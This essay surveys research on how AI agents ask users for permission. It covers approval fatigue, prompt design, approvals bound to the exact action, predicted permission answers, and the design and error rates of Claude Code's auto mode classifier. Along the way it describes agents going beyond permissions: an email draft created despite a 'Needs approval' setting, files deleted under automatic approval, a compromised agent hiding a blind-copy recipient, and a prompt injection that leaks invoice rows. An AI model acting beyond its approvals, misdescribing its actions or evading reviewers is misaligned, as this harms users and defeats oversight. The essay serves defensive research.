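Michael and Roesner tested how AI companies were handling permissions in mid-2026. For each product, they started with a clean setup and granted a few permissions where they could. They then gave the agent tasks that needed those permissions, repeated the tasks under each available setting, and tried to withdraw the access.

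| Agent | When the user had to approve | Problem they found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | According to a setting for each permission | Some actions skipped the prompt under "Needs approval" |
| Claude Cowork, which works on the user's files | Before gaining access to a folder or deleting files in it | The user could not withdraw access from an existing session |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Before every action that had a permission attached | The user could not approve anything in advance |
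| ChatGPT, agent mode | Never, as far as they could find | The browser had no permission settings |
| Codex | When an action needed approval, unless the user turned on automatic review | Automatic review applied to every tool in the session |

In the most surprising case, Claude created an email draft without asking the user, even though drafts were set to "Needs approval", and its log recorded that no approval was required. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic. When they asked Claude why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request, but a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence.

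Skipping that prompt is defensible, because the user had asked for the draft and could delete it. But the setting led users to expect one. A user who wanted to approve every draft could not, because the only other choices were to always allow drafts or to block them.

Claude Cowork sensibly started each new session without the access granted in earlier ones. But earlier sessions remained in the app's history and still had their old access when reopened. As far as Michael and Roesner could tell, users could remove that access only through the operating system, where possible, or by uninstalling the app.

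Academic designs often neglect withdrawing permission too. Of the 21 research proposals in the same paper, only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission after granting it. Without that option, a mistaken answer to a prompt does much more harm, especially if the user gave it in a hurry.

### Approval fatigue among programmers

Programmers have had the most experience with agents that ask often. Coding agents read and edit files and run commands, and many of these steps can trigger a prompt. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their file access between February 2024 and March 2026. The title refers to "YOLO mode" (from "you only live once"), a common name for letting an agent run without asking.

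Of the 290 reports, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing damage. The researchers judged that problems with user approval contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, actions went ahead under automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for a sensible decision. Some reports had both problems.

Some users turned off a safeguard because it got in the way of their work. One Cursor user disabled its protection against deletion so that the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

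The reports show that frequent prompts can lead users to turn them off altogether, which is worse than leaving them unread. The reports don't measure how often agents cause damage, because people are much more likely to write about a lost project than about a session in which automatic approval saved them an hour. They also don't prove that a prompt would have prevented the damage in all 80 cases, since a tired user might have approved the same action.

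Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, just under half said they read the requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved them by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. These are self-reports, so actual carelessness may well be greater.

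One interviewee said that using agents to work faster is pointless if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another was concerned about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Salerno and colleagues also cite a 93% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts. Like the 84% on Android, this could be partly because the requests are reasonable. Even so, someone who finds that nearly every prompt is harmless has little reason to read the next one closely.

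People remained attentive to some kinds of requests. In the survey, 77% said they checked more carefully when an agent wanted to write or delete files or gain extra privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. The PrivaDroid study found a similar pattern on phones. These results suggest that users still have attention to give if the platform doesn't use it up on routine requests.

### What a prompt costs

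If a job involves 200 tool calls and the user takes ten seconds to answer a prompt for each one, answering them all takes about 33 minutes. That doesn't count the time the agent waits while the user is away from the computer, or the user's effort in returning to other work after each interruption.

A user who clicks "allow" after one second gets through the same prompts in 3 minutes 20 seconds. Not reading them saves half an hour per job, and usually nothing bad happens. If the agent asks about only ten of the 200 calls, reading every prompt takes 100 seconds, and rushing saves only 90 seconds.

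Simple arithmetic can also help to decide which calls deserve a prompt. Let r be the chance that a call is harmful, c the chance that the user would notice and stop it, L the time lost if it goes ahead, and t the time the prompt takes. The prompt saves more time than it costs if

r × c × L > t.

Suppose answering a prompt takes ten seconds and the user catches half of all harmful tool calls. If a bad edit takes one minute to undo, prompting saves time only when more than one edit in three is bad. If a bad deletion destroys eight hours of work, prompting saves time when more than one deletion in 1,440 is bad.

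Some harms, such as sending a private message to the wrong person, are hard to express as lost time. The formula also treats c as fixed, although it probably falls as prompts become more frequent. Each unnecessary prompt would then make the necessary ones less effective, which is another reason to leave it out.

### Keeping prompts for acts that cannot be undone

Phone researchers reached a similar conclusion before agents existed. In *How to Ask For Permission* (2012), Felt, Egelman and colleagues argued that human attention is limited and that platforms should save it for severe consequences. Their slides cite a 2010 experiment in which 95% of participants consented to fake Windows security prompts.

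"How to Ask for Permission" (2012) proposes a sequence of questions for choosing how to grant each permission. If the user can easily undo the action, or if abuse would merely be annoying, the platform should allow it automatically and show which app was responsible. Otherwise, if the user starts the action or can alter it, the platform should build consent into the task, as a system photo picker does by giving the app only the photos the user selects. If neither method works, the platform should show a runtime prompt, or ask at installation if the action has to work later without the user present.

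The team applied these questions to 83 smartphone permissions and found that the platform could grant 55% automatically and build approval for another 23% into the user's task. Only 16% needed a runtime prompt, and 6% needed approval at installation. Under this scheme, 20 popular iPhone apps would have shown an average of one runtime prompt for every four apps. The researchers did not test whether people made better decisions this way, so the results are better evidence that platforms can avoid most prompts than that users would be safer.

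Much of the scheme also applies to agents. When the user types "Email Alice the details", the request is a form of consent, like choosing a photo. The agent could show the finished message with a "send" button instead of asking separately for permission to read the booking, look up Alice's address and create a draft. Searching for tables would need no prompt.

Zhong and colleagues built a system along these lines for files, called YoloFS. It lets a coding agent edit and delete freely but keeps the changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. It asks immediately only about access that can't be undone, such as reading a secret key, and only if the user hasn't already decided whether to allow it. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded about 99% of the time, as often as they did without YoloFS, and needed fewer responses from the user. In 11 other tasks with hidden destructive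 effects, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes at the end.

Reading a file can lead to irreversible harm, even though the file stays the same. If an agent sends a password to an attacker, the user can change the password but may be unable to undo what the attacker has already done with it. Yet 98% of respondents in Salerno and colleagues' survey were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. A platform that prompts only for writing and deleting would miss the risk from reading, so it also has to consider how sensitive the data is and where the agent could send it.

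The same function can also be reversible in some cases and not in others. Deleting a file is serious only if there is no recent backup. A restaurant booking may be free to cancel until Friday afternoon and cost $50 to cancel after that. The platform therefore needs information about the particular call, and asking the user is safer when it doesn't have that information.

Saving all review for the end also has a drawback, because an early mistake can spoil everything the agent builds on it, and the user may have to start again. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which 48 participants preferred to confirm intermediate steps rather than only the final result. For a long job, a few checkpoints would be a reasonable compromise, for example after the agent makes a plan and before it contacts anyone.

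Another experiment that Salerno and colleagues describe provides the strongest evidence against relying on exceptions. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some wrote rules in advance about which consequences to allow, while others approved actions one at a time or left them to automatic review. The people who wrote rules blocked less overreach than either other group. They had set most of their rules to "ask", which put off the decision until the agent was running, and they then explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. A platform that wants fewer prompts would probably do better to supply a sensible list of exceptions and let users add to it than to expect them to write one from scratch.

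## Showing the user what is being approved

Suppose the organiser of a staff dinner tells an agent, "Send the restaurant the names and allergies of Friday's guests." A prompt then appears: "Allow Email to send guests.csv?" It makes sense to ask before sending, because the organiser can't take back an email. But the organiser can't give informed consent without knowing which program is requesting permission, what the file contains and who will receive it. The prompt should also show how the email relates to the original request, whether approval covers later emails, and whether the organiser can undo the action.

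### The developer's reason for asking

On phones, the operating system's prompt names the app and the resource, and the developer can add a reason for the request. In *Explanation Beats Context* (2021), Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues tested how much the reason and the timing matter. They recruited 473 people online and gave each person four mock-up apps, with a goal in each, such as holding a conference call. Each app requested one permission, either at launch or when the user reached the feature that needed it. Half of the requests came with a reason.

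Participants granted 74% of requests made at launch without a reason, and 92% of requests made in context with one. Giving a reason multiplied the odds of a grant by 2.7, while asking in context multiplied them by 1.5. Participants also felt better informed when they had seen a reason, especially at launch, when they had little other information.

A higher acceptance rate is good for developers, but it is weak evidence that people made better decisions. The researchers chose the reasons after checking what each app did, so the experiment didn't test whether people would notice a false one. Many probably wouldn't. When participants were asked to recall the reason, 49% of the answers were at least partly right and 45% were unrelated to it. When asked who wrote it, 37% of participants said the phone's operating system.

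That mistake could do more harm with agents, because a single prompt may combine text from the tool's developer, the model and the company that makes the agent. Elbitar and colleagues recommend putting the app's name before the developer's reason. Agent prompts could likewise put the name of the tool or model before any text it wrote.

Real phone apps often give no reason when they ask for a permission. The same team automatically examined 7,998 Android apps and found 2,569 permission requests, 16% of which came with a reason. In about half of those cases, the app said little more than that it needed the permission.

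### What users know before the prompt appears

Users may reach a permission prompt without having read what the app store says about how the app uses data. Google Play has a data safety section in which developers describe what data an app collects and shares. In *From Discovery to Decisions*, Riyadh, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 Android users in the United States about how they find apps and respond to permission requests. Eighteen tended to skip the data safety section because they overlooked it or found it too dense. Fifteen looked at ratings, reviews or download counts instead.

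When a prompt appeared, 14 participants judged it by whether the permission made sense for that kind of app. One deleted the app for an ear-cleaning camera after it asked for access to contacts as well as the camera. But 11 accepted permissions that seemed necessary for the app to work, even if they disliked them. Participants checked less carefully when they already trusted an app because it came from a well-known company or a friend had recommended it. One assumed that the friend had already checked it.

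The participants described their own habits, and 19 interviews cannot show how common each habit is. Riyadh and colleagues also did not test whether a better label would improve how users answer prompts. Still, a prompt that relies on the user having read the store page will probably fail, so the important facts need to be in the prompt.

Checking whether a request fits the program's purpose is also less useful with agents. An ear camera has no obvious need for access to the user's contacts, but a request to send an email always seems to fit an email tool, so the user has to compare the particular email with the task.

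### Commands that hide their effects

Agent prompts often make that comparison difficult. A coding agent might ask to run `npm test`, which runs whatever the project's settings file lists under the name "test". The agent may have just edited that file, but the command still sounds like a harmless check of a program. Tool names can be equally misleading. "Sync contacts" might update the user's address book or copy it to the developer's server.

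*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) compared 21 commercial and open-source agent systems as of April 2026. Fifteen asked users to approve actions while the agent was running, but they showed very different amounts of information.

| What the user sees | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A bare question, such as "Allow this action?" | ChatGPT's Actions feature, which calls outside web services | The user has to guess |
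| The raw command or tool call | Claude Code by default | Only people with technical knowledge can judge it |
| The command and an explanation of the risk | Gemini CLI, when the agent needs wider access | The explanation may be wrong |
| The old and new text of a file | Claude Code's file edits | It works only for changes to text |
| A plan for the whole job | The coding agent Devin | Important details may be missing |
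| A summary that opens to show details | GitHub Copilot's agent mode | The user may never open it |

Wang and colleagues point out that the most informative displays accompany the less common kinds of approval. Users most often have to approve single commands, and those prompts usually explain the least. The comparison is a useful list of options, but it relies mainly on public documentation and does not test how well people decide with each display, so it does not show which one works best.

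More text won't necessarily help either. The confirmation box in Invariant Labs' WhatsApp demonstration, for example, hid most of the message.

### Choices with visible limits

Even when a prompt clearly describes one email, the organiser is still unsure what "Always allow" would permit. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConLeash, a program that builds limits into the choices it offers. When an agent wants to email a file, the user can choose which files it may attach and who may receive them.

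ConLeash describes each tool call by where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the call does, such as reading or deleting. A later call proceeds without a prompt only if it stays within an earlier permission in all four respects. If the organiser lets the agent send files from the dinner folder to the restaurant, the agent can later send a revised seating plan from that folder without asking. It would have to ask again before sending a file from the personnel folder.

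Sixteen people tried ConLeash and an ordinary prompt that offered "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow" for the whole tool, doing three tasks with each. They chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary prompt. ConLeash allowed 41.9% of tool calls under permissions that participants had already given. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash and one had no preference.

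People evidently liked the limited choices, but these figures don't show whether they chose the right limits. Thirteen of the 16 had said beforehand that they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and some may have used the new choices the same way. Even then, hastily approving one folder would usually do less harm than hastily approving the whole tool.

The researchers also ran ConLeash on 984 sequences of tool calls that a language model had generated and they had reviewed. It allowed 98.3% of the legitimate calls without a prompt and caught 99.4% of those that went beyond the user's permission. In recordings of 50 real sessions by six developers, it caught 278 of the 291 calls that crossed a boundary. Li and colleagues labeled those calls using ConLeash's own definition of a boundary, so the score is better evidence that the program applies its rules consistently than that the rules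 match what users want.

ConLeash cannot yet offer a permission "for today", so it only partly settles how long an approval lasts. It also assumes that MCP servers are not malicious. A language model works out the description of each call, which takes about 4.7 seconds, and a mistake in the description can cause an unnecessary prompt or skip a necessary one.

### Approving the exact action

A well-worded prompt doesn't protect the user if the agent can do something else after the user says yes. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) examined ten software kits for building agents. Of the eight approval mechanisms that could be tested for this problem, four allowed an action's details to change between approval and execution.

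A proposal called effect binding would make an approval valid only for the exact action shown to the user. European payment rules already work this way for remote payments. The code that approves a payment must be linked to the amount and the payee, and changing either makes the code invalid.

In one design, the agent sends its tool call to a gateway, a separate program on a computer that the agent does not control. The gateway stores the call, calculates a hash of it and creates an approval card from the stored copy. The user reads the card on a phone and approves the call with a passkey, a cryptographic key that the phone holds. The phone signs the hash with the passkey, and the gateway then runs the stored copy. If the agent submits different details, the gateway refuses them.

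The gateway also lists every recipient in the card's title, makes hidden characters visible, and keeps names the agent chose apart from the gateway's own labels. It puts the agent's explanation in a separate box marked as untrusted.

Approvers can miss an attack when the agent writes the description they see. For example, a user asks an agent to email a report to the boss, and the compromised agent adds a second recipient as a blind copy. The agent's own description mentions only the boss, while the gateway's card names both recipients. Kodathala and colleagues showed each version to 15 current language models acting as approvers. All 15 approved the email when shown the agent's description and refused it when shown the card.

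Across 23 attacks, the models refused 30% of the time when they saw only the agent's description and 98% of the time when they saw the card. Across 11 harmless requests, they never refused when they saw only the description, but refused 16% of the time when they saw the card. Most of these mistaken refusals were due to a flaw in the test, which used dummy text in place of real file contents; 88 of the 103 refusals cited the dummy text. Without those 88, the rate would have been 2%.

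No people took part, so the 98% does not directly measure how a hurried user would respond, but the researchers simulated some human weaknesses. In one set of tests, an attacker's action succeeded 54% of the time when a simulated approver saw only the agent's false description. The card reduced this to 3% when the approver compared the card with the task. Another simulated approver believed the agent's explanation whenever it was visible. For that approver, the card made no difference until the researchers removed the explanation, which reduced the rate to 5%.

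The programmers built these habits into the simulation, so it cannot show how many people have them. But more than a third of participants in the phone study thought the developer's reason came from the operating system, so some users may well trust an explanation in a box marked "untrusted". Hiding the explanation until the user asks for it, or leaving it out, would be safer.

In these tests, using a second device made no measurable difference compared with showing the same trusted card on the agent's own computer. However, none of the tests involved tampering with that computer's display, which is when a separate phone should help. The phone's passkey doesn't display the action, so the user still has to trust the page that shows the card.

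### Including what happened earlier

An approval prompt may describe the next action exactly and still omit what the user needs to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right, because the agent copied the full rows into the file several steps earlier.

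The proposed prompt states the consequence of approval. It quotes the user's original restriction, shows the exact file and recipient, and adds that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows. The user can open the records that support this, but still has to compare the action with the restriction because the prompt does not declare it forbidden.

The researchers tested four versions on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 per version. Every volunteer judged six legitimate and six unsafe requests, which gave 960 decisions.

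| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

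Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The last two rows show the effect of arranging those facts around the consequence, which is much less certain. After adjustment for differences such as the type of task, the consequence prompt reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8 points. The result is promising, but a larger study could find no benefit.

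The consequence prompt also did no better than the log when the problem depended on a chain of steps. Volunteers approved seven of 30 such requests with each version. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files.

Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, far more than most people would see in ordinary use. Suppose only ten of every 1,000 requests are unsafe and people otherwise behave as they did in the study. Replacing the short description with the consequence prompt would prevent about three unsafe approvals, but people would refuse about 58 more legitimate requests. At the median times, the extra reading would take nearly five hours over the 1,000 requests. The tradeoff might be worthwhile for payments or confidential files, but probably not for checking the weather.

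Approval fatigue could easily change those rates. The study also gave volunteers correct statements about each consequence, but in practice software has to find these consequences. Hossain and colleagues report that the software detected 107 of 120 violations in a separate test. A user would get no useful warning about the other 13.

### Rewriting the guest-list prompt

The organiser of the staff dinner asked the agent to send names and allergies. The agent copied rows from the personnel file into guests.csv and left in everyone's mobile number and home address. The prompt "Allow Email to send guests.csv?" doesn't show that the file contains these details. A better prompt could contain the following lines.

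| Question | Text on the prompt | Where the platform gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Who is asking? | "Your assistant, using the Email tool from Northmail" | Its own record of the connected tool and the verified publisher |
| What will happen? | "Send one email to bookings@harbourgrill.example. You have not written to this address before." | The stored tool call and the user's sent mail |
| What data will leave? | "20 people's names, allergies, mobile numbers and home addresses, copied from staff-records.xlsx" | The attachment and the log of earlier steps |
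| For which task? | "You asked: Send the restaurant the names and allergies of Friday's guests." | The user's message, word for word |
| For how long? | "This email only" | The permission system |
| Can you undo it? | "No. You cannot take back the email." | The platform's own rule for sending email |

The organiser can now see that the attachment contains more than the task requires. The choices could be "Send", "Open the file", "Remove phone numbers and addresses" and "Don't send". If the organiser removes the extra columns, the platform should show a new prompt for the new file, because the old approval would no longer match it.

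Every line in the table must come from software that neither the agent nor the tool can alter. A model might summarise the request as "send the guest list", which would make sending the home addresses seem acceptable. A tool could use another company's name, and its developer could label an irreversible action as harmless. The model may add its own explanation, but only in a separate, clearly labelled place, and the prompt should make sense without it.

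Trusted software may be unable to read a scanned document or an encrypted archive, in which case the prompt should state that the platform could not check the contents. The software can confirm the email address, but perhaps not that the address belongs to the restaurant.

The problem is greater with a remote tool. When an agent calls a booking service, the platform can verify which details are sent to the server, but it has only the developer's description, "reserve a table", of what the server will do with them. An accurate prompt would separate the two: "Send your name and phone number to Table Finder. Table Finder describes this action as booking a table."

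The guest-list prompt is about 70 words, too long for a voice assistant to read aloud. The assistant could read out only the recipient and the unexpected data, then send the full prompt to the user's phone, as Alexa does with most permission requests.

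## Letting software answer permission requests

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a table for Friday, and the booking tool requests a phone number. Software could answer for the user in three ways. It could predict the answer from the user's earlier answers, such as the four times they gave a number to other restaurants. It could apply a rule the user wrote beforehand, such as "never share my phone number". Or it could have a model judge whether sending the number fits the request for a table.

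### Predicting answers on phones

Researchers first tried predicting users' permission decisions on phones. In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues followed 131 Android users for an average of 32 days. About once a day, the phone asked the user whether they would have allowed an app's recent access to sensitive data. The researchers used the 4,224 answers, which had no effect on the apps, to train a classifier that predicted whether a user would allow or refuse a request, based mainly on the type of permission, whether the app was visible, and how often the user had refused similar requests.

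The classifier started with what it had learned from other people. After 12 answers from a new user, it matched that user's later answers a median of 96.8% of the time, compared with a median of 84.6% for ask on first use. About half of the participants were easy to predict because they allowed almost everything or refused almost everything. For the other half, ask on first use was right only 64% of the time. The classifier made 43% fewer errors for this group but was still wrong about one time in five.

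The classifier also estimated the confidence of each prediction, so that the phone could prompt the user when confidence was low. In one test, about 90% of requests received high-confidence predictions, which were correct 96.2% of the time, compared with 72% for the rest.

In *Contextualizing Privacy Decisions for Better Prediction (and Protection)* (2018), Wijesekera, Reardon and colleagues then let a classifier control real access. For a week, it allowed or refused apps' requests on phones used by 37 people. To keep apps from crashing after a refusal, the phone usually gave them harmless substitute data. An app refused microphone access, for example, received a recording of whale song.

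A software fault spoiled the classifier's results for six people. For the other 31, the classifier matched their answers 90% of the time, compared with 80% for ask on first use, so it made half as many errors. The paper's headline figure, a 75% reduction in errors, comes from a later analysis of the same answers on a more powerful computer. Participants each answered 12 prompts to train the classifier, and only four people saw another prompt after that. Ask on first use would have shown participants a median of 15 prompts.

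Participants in this study refused 24% of requests, compared with 60% in the earlier study. People may be more lenient when a refusal could stop an app from working. But the two studies covered different sets of permissions, which could explain much of the gap.

### Predicting answers for agents

Wu and colleagues built a similar predictor for agents. They asked 205 participants to imagine training a personal assistant and decide whether it could share particular data with particular tools. The predictor gave a language model the user's earlier decisions, along with details such as age and attitude to privacy. It also used collaborative filtering, which online services use to recommend products, to add the likely answers of people who had made similar choices.

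| What the predictor used | Accuracy | Share of requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier decisions by this user | 66.9% | 100% |
| Decisions from one to four tasks | 77.7% | 100% |
| All available earlier decisions | 85.1% | 100% |
| All available earlier decisions, confident predictions only | 94.4% | 25.9% |

The predictor's 94.4% accuracy applies to only about a quarter of requests. Out of 100 requests, it would answer 26, get one or two of them wrong, and leave 74 to the user. If it answered all 100, it would get about 15 wrong. The phone classifier could answer far more requests confidently, probably because it dealt with ten types of permission that came up repeatedly, while Wu and colleagues' predictor dealt with 142 types of data.

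The 66.9% accuracy is also weak. Users wanted to allow 69.3% of the requests in the test, so a program that approved everything would have scored slightly higher, even though it would be useless as a safeguard. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure of how well a program answers permission requests.

For automatic approvals, a more useful measure is precision, the share of the predictor's approvals that the user would also have approved. With all available history, precision was 92.8%, or about seven wrong grants per 100 automatic approvals.

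This number depends on what the tools request. The predictor approved 85.2% of the requests that users wanted to allow and 15.2% of those they wanted to refuse. If those rates stayed the same but users wanted to refuse half of all requests, 15 of every 100 approvals would be wrong. If users wanted to refuse nine requests in ten, because a tool mostly requested data they wanted to keep private, 62 of every 100 would be wrong.

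The test was also easier than real use. Wu and colleagues counted only the answers "always share" and "never share", and only from the 181 people who had given enough of them. On average, more than half of the answers in the study were some form of "ask me next time", so the accuracy figures leave out the cases that people were least willing to decide in advance.

Accuracy was lowest for some of the most sensitive data. The predictor was always right about fitness goals but right only 59% of the time about payment details, mostly because it denied access that users would have allowed. Wrongly denying access is safer than wrongly allowing it, but the predictor would save users little work when they buy something.

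Even a perfect predictor trained on a user's answers would copy the user's errors. When the agent asked for data that a task did not need and participants wrongly believed it was necessary, they shared it 78% of the time. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may also reflect fatigue, so platforms shouldn't treat them as stable preferences. Refusals can be just as ambiguous. A programmer who rejects one command may object to the whole approach or only to that step, and the predictor cannot distinguish the two unless the prompt lets the programmer specify.

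### When the software should interrupt

The earlier comparison between the cost of a prompt and the harm it prevents also applies to automatic answers, with the software's error rate as the chance of harm. Let p be the chance that the user would not want the access, H the harm if the software grants it anyway, and C the cost of interrupting the user. The software should ask instead of approving when

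p × H > C.

Suppose a prompt takes ten seconds and the user's time is worth $36 an hour, so C is 10 cents. Wu and colleagues' precision gives a p of 0.072. The harms in this table are invented to show how the rule works.

| Data requested by the booking tool | Harm of a wrong grant | Expected harm of approving | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First name | $0.50 | 3.6 cents | Approve |
| Phone number | $5 | 36 cents | Ask |
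| Passport number | $500 | $36 | Ask |

At this error rate, the software should ask whenever a wrong grant would do more than $1.39 of harm. It would need a p below 0.0002, or one in 5,000, to approve access to the passport number without asking, and none of these predictors comes close to that.

The software can also refuse without asking. If a wrong refusal costs W, the expected cost of refusing is (1 − p) × W, where p is the probability that refusing is right. A restaurant has no use for a passport number, so p might be 0.99. If a wrong refusal would waste $2 of the user's time, refusing costs 2 cents on average, less than the 10 cents a prompt costs.

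In the 2017 study, Wijesekera and colleagues also argue that wrongly granting access is probably worse than wrongly denying it, because the user can allow access later but cannot take back data that an app has already received. Yet their classifier counted any prediction with a probability above 60% as confident, whatever data the app requested. Under the rule above, an approval with a 40% chance of being wrong makes sense only if the harm is less than 25 cents.

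A platform would need a separate estimate of p for each request, since an average would hide the difference between requests for fitness goals and requests for payment details. It would also have to check that the estimates are accurate. If the software estimates a 1% chance of error but is wrong 10% of the time, it will approve many requests that it should have referred to the user.

### Rules that users write

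With a written rule, the software doesn't have to guess what the user wants, but the user has to decide before knowing the details. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested how well this works in the 113-person experiment that Salerno and colleagues described. Participants from outside the software industry supervised 18 scripted actions by an agent. The user's tasks required 11 of them. The other seven were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 pass to an airport lounge.

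One group of users approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model approved some actions and left the rest to the user. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

| Group | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when prompted | Prompts per person |
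|---|---|---|---|
| Approved each action | 59.6% | 40.3% | 18.0 |
| Automatic review | 53.9% | 46.1% | 10.0 |
| Wrote rules | 39.6% | 66.8% | 10.9 |

The people who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants explicitly approved 133, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

Broad categories partly explain why so many people chose "ask". Choosing "never" for spending would have blocked the airport ride that the task required, so "ask" was reasonable there. But 23 of the 35 people also chose "ask" for reading private information, even though every action in that category was overreach. Choosing "never" would have blocked nothing the task required, though they couldn't have known that in advance.

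This group may have approved so much more when prompted because writing the rules made people feel they had already taken care of safety, but Yan did not test this. The comparison is also imperfect because the group saw prompts only for actions covered by an "ask" rule. In addition, after the first 100 submissions, Yan assigned all new participants to the rule-writing group because it had too few people. The result held among the earlier, randomly assigned participants, although only 16 of them had written rules. After correction for multiple comparisons, the rule-writing group still differed reliably from the group that approved each action, but not from the group with automatic review.

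In this experiment, the automatic reviewer referred all seven overreaching actions to users, who approved nearly half of them. Better detection would not have helped, because the failures were in how users answered the prompts.

Unlike Yan's participants, who left decisions open, programmers often write rules that allow too much. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed anything written in a programming language such as Python, which in effect allows almost any command. The programmers probably wrote such broad rules to stop the prompts.

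Software also has to work out which tools a rule covers. Yan built a program that used a language model to sort tools into categories by their descriptions, and tested it on 120 tools. In a simulation of "never" rules, it failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged to the forbidden category and stopped 4% of those that didn't. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the first figure to 11% but raised the second to 7%. The test used ordinary descriptions, so a developer who set out to mislead the program might get forbidden tools past it more often.

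Yan suggests the software could propose narrower rules based on what the user does. For example, after the user approves several messages to Alice, it could offer to allow messages to her without asking, but keep asking about new recipients. This could work if the user confirms the rule and the software ignores approvals given too quickly for the user to have read the request.

### Automatic review in coding agents

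Claude Code's version of automatic review is called auto mode, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original design. Claude Code could read files and edit files inside the project without review. It could also take actions that the user's rules allowed, though auto mode suspended very broad rules, such as one allowing all Python programs. A classifier judged everything else, including other commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.

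The classifier was a language model that worked in two stages. The first gave a quick yes or no and leaned towards blocking. If it blocked an action, the second stage reasoned about the action and could allow it. If the second stage also blocked it, the agent received the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system stopped and asked the user.

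The classifier read the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. This made it harder for the agent to persuade the classifier to approve an action, and for hostile text in a web page to reach the classifier. A separate check scanned tool results for prompt injection before the agent read them.

Anthropic measured the errors of this design on three sets of actions:

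| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees | Wrongly blocked 8.5% | Wrongly blocked 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Missed 6.6% | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | Missed 1.8% | Missed 5.7% |

The second stage removed most of the needless blocks but let more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure is the most relevant to an agent's ordinary mistakes, but it comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

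If one in every 1,000 reviewed actions were dangerous, 10,000 actions would include ten dangerous ones. The classifier would stop about eight of them and also block about 40 harmless actions, so most blocks would be mistakes. That is tolerable when the agent only has to make one more attempt after a mistake, but it would be a nuisance if every block interrupted the user.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" some proposed changes to a program, and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history. The request sounds like permission but does not clearly cover that action. AmPermBench, a 2026 benchmark by Ji, Li and colleagues, focuses on such ambiguous requests. According to Yan, it also found that automatic permission systems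 missed some actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

### Comparing the reviewer with people

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. It justified the decision partly with an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study was measuring. At some point, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command.

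The testers refused the commands 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate did not fall. The testers' decline is unusually direct evidence of approval fatigue.

A person checking alongside auto mode would have added little. The testers refused only six commands that auto mode allowed, so the two together would have caught 89.6% of the dangerous commands. However, the testers were working in a test environment with no project of their own to lose, and programmers protecting their own work might be more careful. Anthropic also chose the dangerous commands, and it benefits when people let its agents run for longer.

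These results change the calculation for the phone number, because the rule p × H > C assumes that the user always answers correctly. If users catch only 13.6% of wrong requests, asking prevents about 5 cents of the 36 cents of expected harm, which is less than the 10 cents the prompt costs. A platform that cannot rely on users' attention would do better to refuse the request, or have the agent book without a phone number, than to show another prompt.

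Users do pay attention to some decisions. Anthropic found that users approved 97% of individual permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented. This suggests that people read plans before answering, but it doesn't measure their attention to safety, since they may reject a plan simply because it is a poor one.

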